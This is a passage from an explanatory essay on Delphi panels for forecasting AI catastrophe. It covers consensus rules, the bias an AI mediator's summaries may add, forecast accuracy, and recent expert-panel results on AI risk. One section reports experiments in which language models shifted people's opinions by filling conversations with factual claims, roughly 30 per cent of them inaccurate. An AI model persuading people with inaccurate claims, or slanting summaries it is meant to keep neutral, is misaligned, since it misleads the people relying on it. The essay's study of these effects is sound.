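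Stopping as soon as the panel passes the threshold adds a further bias. Suppose opinions on a question are not converging but vary a little each time people answer. If the panel has a 20 per cent probability of passing by chance in any one round, and the rounds are independent, it has a 59 per cent probability (1 − 0.8⁴) of passing at least once in four rounds. A facilitator who runs up to four rounds and stops at the first pass will therefore report consensus on most such questions.

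Many facilitators also apply the rule to each question separately, retiring the questions that pass and sending the rest out again, much as Gordon and Helmer did. This retests questions that failed by chance but not those that passed by chance. Asking a random sample of the retired questions again in the last round would show how often the agreement holds.

The prospect of more rounds can wear panellists down. Sackman thought that even determined holdouts might give in to spare everyone "the dreary routine of another round". If the facilitator announces that the study will continue until the panel agrees, anyone who dissents makes more work for themselves and everyone else. If the number of rounds is fixed, a panellist can't shorten the study by giving in.

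Facilitators can also stop when answers become stable, whether or not the panellists agree. The organisers of the transport study proposed measuring stability by counting how many students gave each rating in two successive rounds, adding up the differences, halving the total because each change of mind alters two counts, and dividing by the number of students. For one goal, this showed a net shift of six of the 21 students (29 per cent) between the first and second rounds, and of two (10 per cent) between the second and third. The organisers treated anything below 15 per cent as stable, because about that much movement occurred even among students who already held the most popular view.

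The measure counts net changes, so two students who swap ratings cancel each other out. Its advantage is that a panel can finish the study while still split into two settled camps. *The Delphi Technique* (1986) reports that groups in a six-round study reached stability after the fourth round, which offers some support for the traditional length. But conformity can also produce stability. If the invented panellists kept following the revision rule, their answers would eventually settle very close to 1 per cent.

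Facilitators can limit all these problems by publishing the consensus threshold, the number of rounds and how they will treat retired questions before the first answers arrive. They can also report the result under two or three other thresholds, so that readers know if the consensus disappears when the threshold rises from 75 to 80 per cent.

### Whether an AI mediator adds pressure

In an ordinary Delphi panel, members are drawn towards the group's median. An AI mediator's text may also draw them towards whatever estimate it seems to favour. Suppose the facilitator hides the median, but the model's summary reads as if the risk were about 5 per cent, and each of nine invented panellists moves a tenth of the way to that figure. The spread of estimates falls by 10 per cent and the median rises from 1 to 1.4 per cent, although no panellist ever gave an answer of 5 per cent. The summary has influenced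 the result more than most of the panellists did, but its implied estimate isn't recorded alongside theirs.

A human facilitator can do the same, as the false-figure experiments show. But a facilitator's slant affects one study, while the same model may write summaries for hundreds of panels and slant them all the same way. Readers could then mistake the agreement between those panels for independent confirmation.

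Language models can change opinions. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in Science that they had asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average. The effect was still there two months later, so politeness towards the model is unlikely to explain it.

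In follow-up experiments by the same group, the effect was about as large when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so special trust in machines does not seem to explain it. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence.

In a study published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive version moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly 30 per cent of its factual claims were inaccurate. People were responding to what looked like evidence and had little chance to check it during a short conversation.

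Neither set of experiments fully separates the effect of evidence from that of fluency, because a model that supplies more claims also has to express them well. A facilitator could separate the two by giving one group a polished summary and another a plain list of the same claims in the same order. If panellists who read the polished summary change their estimates more, the difference comes from the prose.

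The results may not carry over to experts on AI risk. The participants were members of the public, often discussing questions they had not studied, whereas most specialists have already heard the main arguments. The models were also trying to change participants' minds, but a Delphi mediator is supposed to report views without advocating one. A 16-point effect on an agreement scale also does not imply a change of 16 percentage points in a probability estimate. On the other hand, today's models are more capable than those in the experiments, and a panellist who expects a neutral summary may be less guarded than someone who knows they are in an argument.

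Even neutral feedback can exert pressure. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes an experiment in which people saw only a summary of the group's answers before revising their own, and social influence was still substantial. A mediator that drafts a shared position may add more pressure than one that passes on objections, since only the joint statements brought groups closer together in the Habermas Machine experiments.

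Facilitators can reduce the risk through how they use the model. An AI interviewer can record a panellist's estimate and reasons before presenting any opposing argument, so that its first questions do not influence the baseline. Any factual claim in a summary should come from a panellist's rationale or cite a source the panel can open. The model should not add its own facts to strengthen a case, because readers would mistake them for the panel's evidence.

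The facilitator can also measure directly how much a model's summary shifts panellists' estimates. Two models would summarise the same rationales, and the facilitator would randomly assign members of each camp to read one summary, the other, or the rationales themselves. Suppose matched groups gave average estimates of 3 per cent after reading one summary and 8 per cent after reading the other. If the groups were large enough to rule out chance, the difference would have to come from the summaries, since the arguments being summarised were identical.

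## Whether agreement makes the answer more accurate

If one AI-written summary leads a group of experts to an average estimate of 3 per cent and another leads a matched group to 8 per cent, at least one of the averages is wrong, however closely the experts in each group agree. Agreement therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, but the two are related, as a short piece of algebra shows.

### What narrowing does to the error

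For any set of numerical estimates and any true value:

squared error of the group's mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. To see why the equation holds, call the true value *T*, the group's mean *m* and a panellist's estimate *x*. Each panellist's error, *x* − *T*, is the sum of (*x* − *m*) and (*m* − *T*). Squaring these sums and averaging them over the panel gives the variance plus the squared error of the mean. The cross-terms cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The equation therefore holds however the experts arrived at their estimates.

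Suppose three panellists estimate a quantity at 10, 20 and 60, and the true value is 20. The table shows their first answers and three ways they might revise them.

| | Estimates | Mean | Average squared error of members | Variance | Squared error of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10, 20, 60 | 30 | 566.7 | 466.7 | 100 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 20, 25, 45 | 30 | 216.7 | 116.7 | 100 |
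| Only the highest moves halfway | 10, 20, 45 | 25 | 241.7 | 216.7 | 25 |
| Only the two lowest move halfway | 20, 25, 60 | 35 | 541.7 | 316.7 | 225 |

When everyone moves halfway towards the group's answer, the average individual error falls by more than half, but the group's answer is exactly as wrong as before. Most panellists have become more accurate by copying the group, but the panellist at 20, who was right, has moved away from the truth.

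In the last row, the spread narrows and the average individual error falls a little, but the group's answer becomes less accurate. A facilitator who saw only the estimates would report convergence in all three cases.

The economist Scott Page, who popularised the identity, calls it the diversity prediction theorem. Adding variety does not by itself reduce the error, so the name can mislead. A fourth panellist who answered 200 would greatly increase the variance but also raise the squared error of the mean from 100 to about 2,756. Diversity helps when people make different mistakes of a similar size that offset one another. If every panellist makes the same mistake, the variance is zero and the mean is as wrong as each answer.

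Convergence affects the median even less, because the median moves only if someone crosses it or the middle panellist changes their answer. In the nine-person panel, it stayed at 1 per cent through four rounds of drift, so any error in it remained the same.

Revision can improve the mean only if panellists move by different amounts. According to Bolger and colleagues' 2023 paper, less accurate panellists must move towards the more accurate ones by more than the more accurate move towards them. The third row of the table meets this condition, but the fourth does not. Nobody on a real panel knows who is less accurate, so something else has to make the less accurate panellists more willing to move.

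### Dalkey's almanac questions

The RAND experiments of 1968 suggest that answers do become more accurate as a group moves towards agreement, at least with students. Dalkey gave 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, about 350 questions whose answers he could look up, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After each round, he usually showed them the median and quartiles of the group's answers.

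Dalkey compared the medians before and after feedback for 220 of the questions. The median became more accurate on 89, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Feedback therefore improved 64 per cent of the medians that changed, but only 40 per cent of all the medians. If a median had been equally likely to improve or get worse, a split this uneven would have occurred less than one time in a hundred. The improvement was small compared with the amount of convergence.

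Reflection alone did not make the answers more accurate. One group answered twenty questions again a day later without feedback, and its median improved on nine and worsened on nine. Another group answered again after half an hour, also without feedback, and its median improved on four and worsened on seven. In a comparison group that received statistical feedback, the median improved on eight and worsened on five.

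Dalkey explained the gain in accuracy by distinguishing "holdouts", who kept their first answer, from "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts tended to be nearer the truth from the start, so when the swingers moved towards the group, its mean moved towards the holdouts and usually towards the right answer. This accounts for only part of the gain. Among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth also moved more, as if they partly knew they were wrong. Dalkey called these two influences the pull of the median and the pull of the true answer, and found the first much stronger.

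Dalkey concluded from that imbalance that "too much convergence has occurred". On the first round, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of answers, so agreement was a sign of accuracy. On the second round, the error was larger for the same spread. Agreement that people reach separately is therefore better evidence of accuracy than equally close agreement after feedback. Even agreement reached separately is a weak guide to any one question, because the correlation between spread and error across individual questions was only 0.26.

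Dalkey suggested telling panellists only where they stood in the group, which would give them a reason to think again without giving them a number to copy. In the invented panel, the panellist at 20 per cent would learn that six of the nine had given lower answers, but not that the median was 1 per cent.

Adding written reasons to the statistics did not make the students more accurate. In another experiment, small groups exchanged reasons over several rounds, and their answers were best in the second round and then got worse. Bolger and Wright nevertheless argue that detailed reasoning is panellists' best clue to the direction of the truth. These results and their argument could both be right, because students guessing at telephone numbers have few reasons worth sharing. Accuracy did improve when RAND later fed back a relevant fact.

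The almanac questions resemble a forecast of AI catastrophe in how widely the answers varied. The students' answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, so a hundredfold gap is not unusual among people who are guessing. But the students had no attachment to their guesses, and they were most accurate when they had about 30 seconds to answer. Most of them also shared ordinary knowledge, such as the rough population of Africa, that feedback could draw on. Dalkey warned against carelessly applying the results to experts, and noted that when a group's first answer was already very accurate, changes tended to make it worse.

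### Learning or induced consensus

*Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* (Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues, 2011) examines whether less accurate people also change their answers more in real forecasting, and whether the process "simply induces consensus". In its study of Australian rules football forecasts, people who were less confident than the others were more likely to change their forecasts. This helps the group if more confident people know more, but harms it if the best-informed people are the least confident.

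The study judged the forecasts against the expectations of expert sports pundits, not the match results. This is reasonable because an unlikely result can make a sound forecast look foolish. But if the pundits share a mistake, a panel that makes the same mistake scores well. A facilitator who scored an AI-risk panel against the views of prominent researchers would have the same problem, because the score would measure agreement between the two groups.

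The 2023 experiment let people revise yes-or-no forecasts after reading other people's reasons, and checked the forecasts against real outcomes. On nine of the ten questions, between 20 and 50 per cent of participants were wrong at first, which left room for improvement. On most questions, slightly more forecasts changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But on one question clearly more changed from right to wrong, and accuracy did not improve overall. Neither the size of the group nor the variety of its arguments affected accuracy.

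This result is less damaging to Delphi than it looks. The experiment always showed people a set of answers in which two thirds contradicted their own, whether or not they were right, so the number of people on each side gave no clue to the correct answer. On an ordinary panel it would have been a strong clue, because the majority began with the right answer on eight of the ten questions and opinion was evenly split on the other two. The experiment tested whether people can recognise the better arguments without that clue, and on these questions they could not. Bolger and colleagues observe that a persuasive argument is not necessarily a good guide to what will happen.

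On AI risk, both sides have persuasive arguments and neither can point to outcomes. If exchanging reasons does not reliably make people's answers more accurate on a question whose answer will be known within months, a facilitator can't assume that it will on a question about 2100.

### Delphi against other ways of pooling opinions

The best-known summary of the evidence is *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review by the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright. They counted how often each method had produced the better judgements across the published comparisons.

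| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Other method better | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple average of separate opinions | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Against other structured methods, Rowe and Wright found no consistent lead for Delphi.

The first row is fairly strong evidence. If both methods were equally good and ties are set aside, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 studies less than one time in a hundred. The second row is only suggestive, because Delphi would win at least five of six about one time in nine. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) dropped two of the studies because they had not measured accuracy on numerical judgements. Delphi then led by three to one with two ties, and chance would produce a lead at least that large nearly one time in three.

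Counting studies also ignores the size of each difference and treats large and small experiments alike. Rowe and Wright warned that the laboratory versions differed considerably from the original method and did little to control how much the panellists knew or what feedback they saw. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that few validation studies existed and that these often did not report the conditions a reader would need to know.

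One reason for the shortage is the number of participants required. A group of nine who have talked to one another counts as one observation, not nine. Bolger and colleagues calculate that a standard comparison of Delphi groups of five and nine would need 60 groups of each size, or 840 people. The two earlier studies of group size were far smaller. One had at most seven observations in each condition and found that larger groups became more confident while their accuracy fell slightly. The other tested a single group of each size and found no clear pattern.

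Graefe and Armstrong's own experiment is among the more direct comparisons of four methods. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, most with four to six members, to estimate ten percentages. For one question, the students were given the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 1900 and had to estimate the share in 2000.

| Method | How the group worked | Average error, in percentage points |
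|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Two anonymous rounds, with everyone's estimates and comments in between | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | Private estimates, then discussion, then private estimates again | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | Trading contracts whose final value depended on the right answer | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | Free discussion leading to a joint estimate | 7.21 |

The ranking matches what most advocates of structured methods would expect, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Delphi was the only structured method that clearly beat a simple average of its members' first estimates. Graefe and Armstrong note that the students had little to tell one another, because they all drew on the same general knowledge, and that no bosses attended the meetings. Both features would tend to make Delphi's advantage over meetings smaller in this experiment than in a workplace.

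The students' opinions of the methods were a poor guide to how accurate the methods were. The students enjoyed talking face to face and found the ordinary meetings cooperative, but those who took part in these meetings had the least confidence in their group's answers. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement, but also the most confidence in their group's answers.

*An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (Sniezek, 1989) compared four ways for groups to forecast sales in their own workplaces: Delphi, a consensus discussion, a structured debate, and letting one member decide. All four were more accurate than the average of the individual forecasts, which were biased. Averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares, but discussing or rethinking the forecasts sometimes can. Since even letting one member decide beat the average, the gain did not depend on Delphi's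 anonymity or controlled feedback.

Prediction markets did worse in the student experiment than their reputation suggests they would. In a study that Graefe and Armstrong cite, a market on US presidential elections came closer to the result than 74 per cent of 964 individual polls. When other researchers averaged the polls and adjusted them for known patterns, the market's advantage disappeared. Delphi studies need a similarly fair comparison. Beating one expert is easy, so they should test whether the extra rounds produce a more accurate answer than the average of everyone's first answers.

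The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds open discussion to Delphi. Participants research a question and give a private estimate, usually with a lowest and highest plausible value. They then see one another's estimates and discuss them to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards they give second private estimates, which the facilitator averages. In a study published in 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues had 76 people in eight groups estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and the second round improved them further.

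That study did not compare IDEA with a standard Delphi, so it can't show whether open discussion adds anything to written feedback. Older evidence is discouraging. Campbell's Delphi groups forecast economic indices, then met to discuss nine of them, and their forecasts got worse on seven. Groups that had been free to work as they liked also discussed nine indices, and their forecasts improved on six.

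Asking for a range may be the more useful part of IDEA. Dalkey asked 30 students for low, middle and high estimates of each quantity. After feedback, their median improved on ten questions and worsened on one. This was the largest gain in the series, though the experiment had no comparison group.

### Checking long-range forecasts afterwards

Almanac questions have known answers, but people mostly use Delphi for questions about the future. Some of the early forecasts are now old enough to check, though it is hard to decide what counts as coming true. Gordon and Helmer's 1964 panels, which included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, made forecasts to the year 2000 and beyond.

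Whether extra rounds made a forecast more accurate can depend on how its wording is interpreted. The median date for personality-changing drugs fell from 2050 in the second round to 1983 in the fourth. The antidepressant Prozac went on sale in the United States in 1988. If Prozac counts, the second-round answer was 62 years too late and the final answer was five years too early, so the extra rounds made the forecast much more accurate. If the panellists meant drugs that people take to change their character at will, the final answer is already more than 40 years too early, and the second-round answer may prove closer.

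Japan has run large national Delphi surveys of science and technology since 1971. Reviewers later found that about two thirds of the developments listed in the first survey had happened at least in part. "In part" is a generous standard, and the figure means little without a comparison, since a panel that listed only easy developments would do even better. To learn whether Delphi itself helped, a reviewer would need the first-round and final forecast dates for every item, and a rule for judging the items that wasn't written to fit the outcomes.

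*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) compared forecasting methods more generally. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods did best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Those about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but the reason was not clear from the data. The finding about experts is encouraging for predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe, though asking whether it will do so by 2100 also involves timing. The forecasts in such reviews are also mostly about things people were trying to build, rather than disasters they were trying to avoid.

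### Events that nobody can score

The error identity still holds for a forecast of existential catastrophe, but a facilitator can calculate only one of its three terms, the variance of the answers. The other two, the group's error and its members' average error, depend on a true value that nobody knows. When the variance falls, the members may have become more accurate on average, the group may have become less accurate, or both.

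Waiting does not by itself make scoring possible. Forecasters usually score a probability by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 100 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. (On a scale from 0 to 1, this is the Brier score.) Suppose 100 unrelated disasters each have a true probability of 1 per cent. One forecaster correctly gives each a 1 per cent chance, and another gives each 0.1 per cent. The correct forecaster's squared error is larger by about 1 point for each disaster that does not happen, and smaller by about 179 points for each one that does.

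If 100 independent disasters each have a 1 per cent chance of happening, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none does. In that case, a forecaster who put each chance at 0.1 per cent gets a better score than one who correctly said 1 per cent. With 1,000 disasters, the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of ten would still score better about 7 per cent of the time. A panel on AI catastrophe has only one event to score, and if it happens, nobody may survive to score the forecasts.

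Prediction markets fail here for a similar reason. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) point out in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* that markets need clear outcomes to determine who gets paid. Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so even traders who think it likely have no reason to bet on it, and the price would be low whatever they believed. A bet that humanity survives also ties up money for decades. At 4 per cent interest, even someone certain of receiving a dollar in 2100 should pay less than 6 cents for it today.

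Dalkey's mechanism may not carry over either. It worked because the people who kept their answers tended to know more. On AI risk, panellists may keep their answers because they understand the subject, or only because they have a public position to defend, like the interest-group representatives on the agricultural policy panel. If the panellists who keep their answers are just the most committed, the others' revisions will move the group towards those answers whether or not they are more accurate.

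Which panellist should move more depends on whether error is measured in percentage points or ratios. Suppose a perfectly informed forecaster would put the risk at 3 per cent. A panellist at 20 per cent is too high by 17 points, or a factor of about 7. A panellist at 0.1 per cent is too low by only 2.9 points, but by a factor of 30. The worried panellist is therefore less accurate than the sceptic in points but more accurate in ratios. Dalkey mostly measured error in ratios because his students' answers differed so widely. For a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, the difference in points may matter more, since expected losses rise in proportion to the probability. A facilitator who claims that feedback has improved a panel's accuracy should therefore say which scale they used.

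A facilitator can still test part of the process. The questionnaire could include 30 related questions that will have answers within a year, with the same feedback and chance to revise. Once the answers are known, the facilitator can check whether panellists with larger first-round errors moved further. If the less accurate half moved 40 per cent of the way to the group's mean and the more accurate half moved 10 per cent, feedback probably helped on those questions. If both halves moved 25 per cent, feedback mostly just brought the panel's answers closer together.

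Success on questions that resolve within a year would give some reason to trust the panel's revisions, but only a limited one. Knowledge of current trends helps in forecasting next year, while the risk by 2100 depends on how people will handle systems that do not yet exist. If the whole panel shares a mistaken assumption about those systems, the mistake might not affect any of its short-term forecasts.

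Some errors can be detected before the outcome is known. A panellist who gives a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2050 and a 3 per cent chance by 2100 has made a mistake, because the second period contains the first. So has anyone whose overall estimate falls outside the range between their estimates with and without outside checks on AI research. A facilitator can return such answers for correction before calculating the median. Two panellists whose answers pass these tests can still differ by a factor of a hundred.

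## What happened when experts on AI risk were brought together

Since 2022, researchers have run four projects in which people with very different views of AI risk gave forecasts and explained them. Only one was a Delphi study in the usual sense; the others were a tournament, a joint investigation by two opposed groups, and a monthly survey. All four bear on whether people who disagree this widely come to agree when they read each other's reasons or watch the same events.

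### Four months of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions were about the next few years and others about the end of the century. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so participants had a reason to put their best case to people who disagreed.

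*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group changed the other's views much. In the tournament's full report of 2023, the median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, roughly an eightfold gap. The following year, the organisers recruited groups because they disagreed, and the gap between them was more than a hundredfold.

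Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. They argue that it is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

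The contrast between ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones could also arise if these participants believed that people could not control machines far more capable than themselves, but didn't expect such machines within five years. It is harder to explain that way why they misjudged other people's forecasts. They may have mostly discussed AI with people who agreed with them.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

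Some critics of the tournament thought the participants had spent too little time on AI and had not met the right experts. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their dispute together. It described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Twenty-two people spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The organisers asked them to look for cruxes, preferably ones that would be settled by 2030.

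Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested concerned experts, as did others in the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
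| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of people die within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Any of several severe harms from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the two medians narrowed from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and the ratio between them fell from 250 to 167. Nearly all the movement was on the concerned side, and much of it had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

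Some of the movement may also be regression to the mean. The organisers picked people with very high or very low estimates, and extreme answers tend to be a little less extreme when people are asked again. Both medians moved in the direction this would predict. A comparison group that answered twice without any discussion would have shown the size of the effect, but the project's 22 people were too few to form one.

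The organisers judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the stalemate. But a commenter on the Institute's post noted that the concerned group began its summary of its own position with the claim that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics left this claim out when they summarised that position.

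That claim can greatly change an estimate. Suppose the outcome depends on five independent steps, each with an even chance of going well. The probability of catastrophe is 3 per cent (0.5⁵) if catastrophe requires all five to go wrong, but 97 per cent if survival requires all five to go right. A sceptic who has learned every step of the concerned group's argument, but still assumes that catastrophe is the outcome that requires every step to go wrong, has missed the reason the group's estimate is high.

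The two groups agreed almost exactly about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often it would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The two groups also gave similar answers for the next thousand years, but that question covered a longer period and counted outcomes short of collapse, such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics may therefore have expected a disaster similar to the one the concerned group expected, but later, or a milder one.

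### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran their three Delphi rounds in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 panellists, 79 per cent finished the process, which used the pre-filled forms and AI-generated summaries described earlier. The panel included 163 of the 826 invitees the researchers could track. The other 109 panellists came through channels without a known response rate, including a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than experts in general.

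The panel rated 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each one, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Panellists rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

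Assuming that organisations and governments took no new measures, the panel's mean estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That estimate fell to about 12 per cent in a scenario with "pragmatic" safeguards. The researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

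The panel agreed far less about the worst outcomes than about typical ones. Most experts' expected severity was near the middle of the scale, a level called "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Disagreement was greater for risks without past cases to count, such as misaligned AI and the concentration of power, than for familiar ones like cybercrime. A panel can therefore appear fairly united about AI's harms in general even when its members disagree sharply about existential risk.

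The averages do not show how much the experts disagreed. The mean is 21 per cent if ten experts all answer 21, but also if five answer 1 and five answer 41. Saeri and colleagues print a 95 per cent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 beside the figure for dangerous capabilities. This interval estimates how much the mean might vary with another sample of similar experts. A hurried reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion, but most panellists could have answered outside it.

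The findings also reach the public with fewer qualifications. In the paper, Saeri and colleagues warn that their probabilities summarise beliefs and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". The headline of the project's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", although the sentence below it attributes the judgement to experts.

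The researchers set a consensus rule for ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who should address it. At least 90 per cent of answers had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 per cent (50 per cent in their supplement) had to match it exactly. Among cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent met the rule, compared with 14 per cent for "moderately vulnerable". They set no such rule for severity, which was sensible because a threshold would have discarded the shape of each person's answer.

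Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the ratings moved between rounds, so their study can't show whether feedback brought the panel closer to agreement. They suggest that an adversarial collaboration might resolve the questions their Delphi study left open. The 2023 project gives little reason to expect it would, although that project helped identify where the disagreement lay.

### A panel that answers every month

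The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected monthly forecasts from the same people since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

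Murphy and colleagues found that 51 per cent of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and 49 per cent from each expert's own uncertainty. So even if somebody could tell which expert to trust, about half the uncertainty would remain on average.

Because LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, it can show whether individuals change their minds, which ordinary surveys can't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI in surveys of researchers moved from 2061 to 2047 within a few years. The researchers may have been responding to real progress, or they may have kept up an old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away.

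In the spring of 2026 the panel again answered a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale of technologies where credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8 and agriculture is at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17.

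Both groups' answers rose, so the change was not just extreme answers drifting back towards the middle. The most likely cause is nine months of AI news, which everyone on the panel could see. So events seem to have narrowed the gap between these two groups more than argument did in 2022, though on a much less contentious subject. A person can expect AI to matter as much as agriculture and still think extinction is very unlikely.

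LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, came closer to the main dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid. Both figures fall between the medians of the two 2023 groups, although the threshold is much lower than existential catastrophe.

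Superforecasters gave smaller disasters a higher probability than experts did, reversing the usual order. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, and the median expert gave 62 per cent. Superforecasters also no longer expected artificial general intelligence later than experts did. Their median date, if the technology arrives this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. "Superforecaster" is therefore becoming a poor label for the sceptical side, even if many sceptics about extinction are superforecasters.

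One LEAP question shows how easily a survey's wording can mislead. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. Its organisers wanted an answer they could score later, and counting votes was easier than settling how fast AI had advanced.

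The two questions can have different answers. Suppose a panellist sees a 30 per cent chance of rapid progress, and thinks that 85 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 15 per cent if it does not. The share of the panel they should expect to choose "rapid" is 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 15 = 36 per cent. A panellist who misreads the question and gives the probability of rapid progress answers 30, and one who gives the most likely single result answers 15. After readers pointed out the mismatch, Murphy and colleagues corrected the paper, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, now has the new wording too. The panellists' answers cannot be corrected, because nobody knows which question each panellist had in mind.

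### What the forecasters got right

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Three of the four questions below were about scores on standard tests for language models. The fourth was about AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

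| Probability given to what actually happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and reached a similar verdict. By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but predicted a best score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Todd reports that models reached 94 per cent by September.

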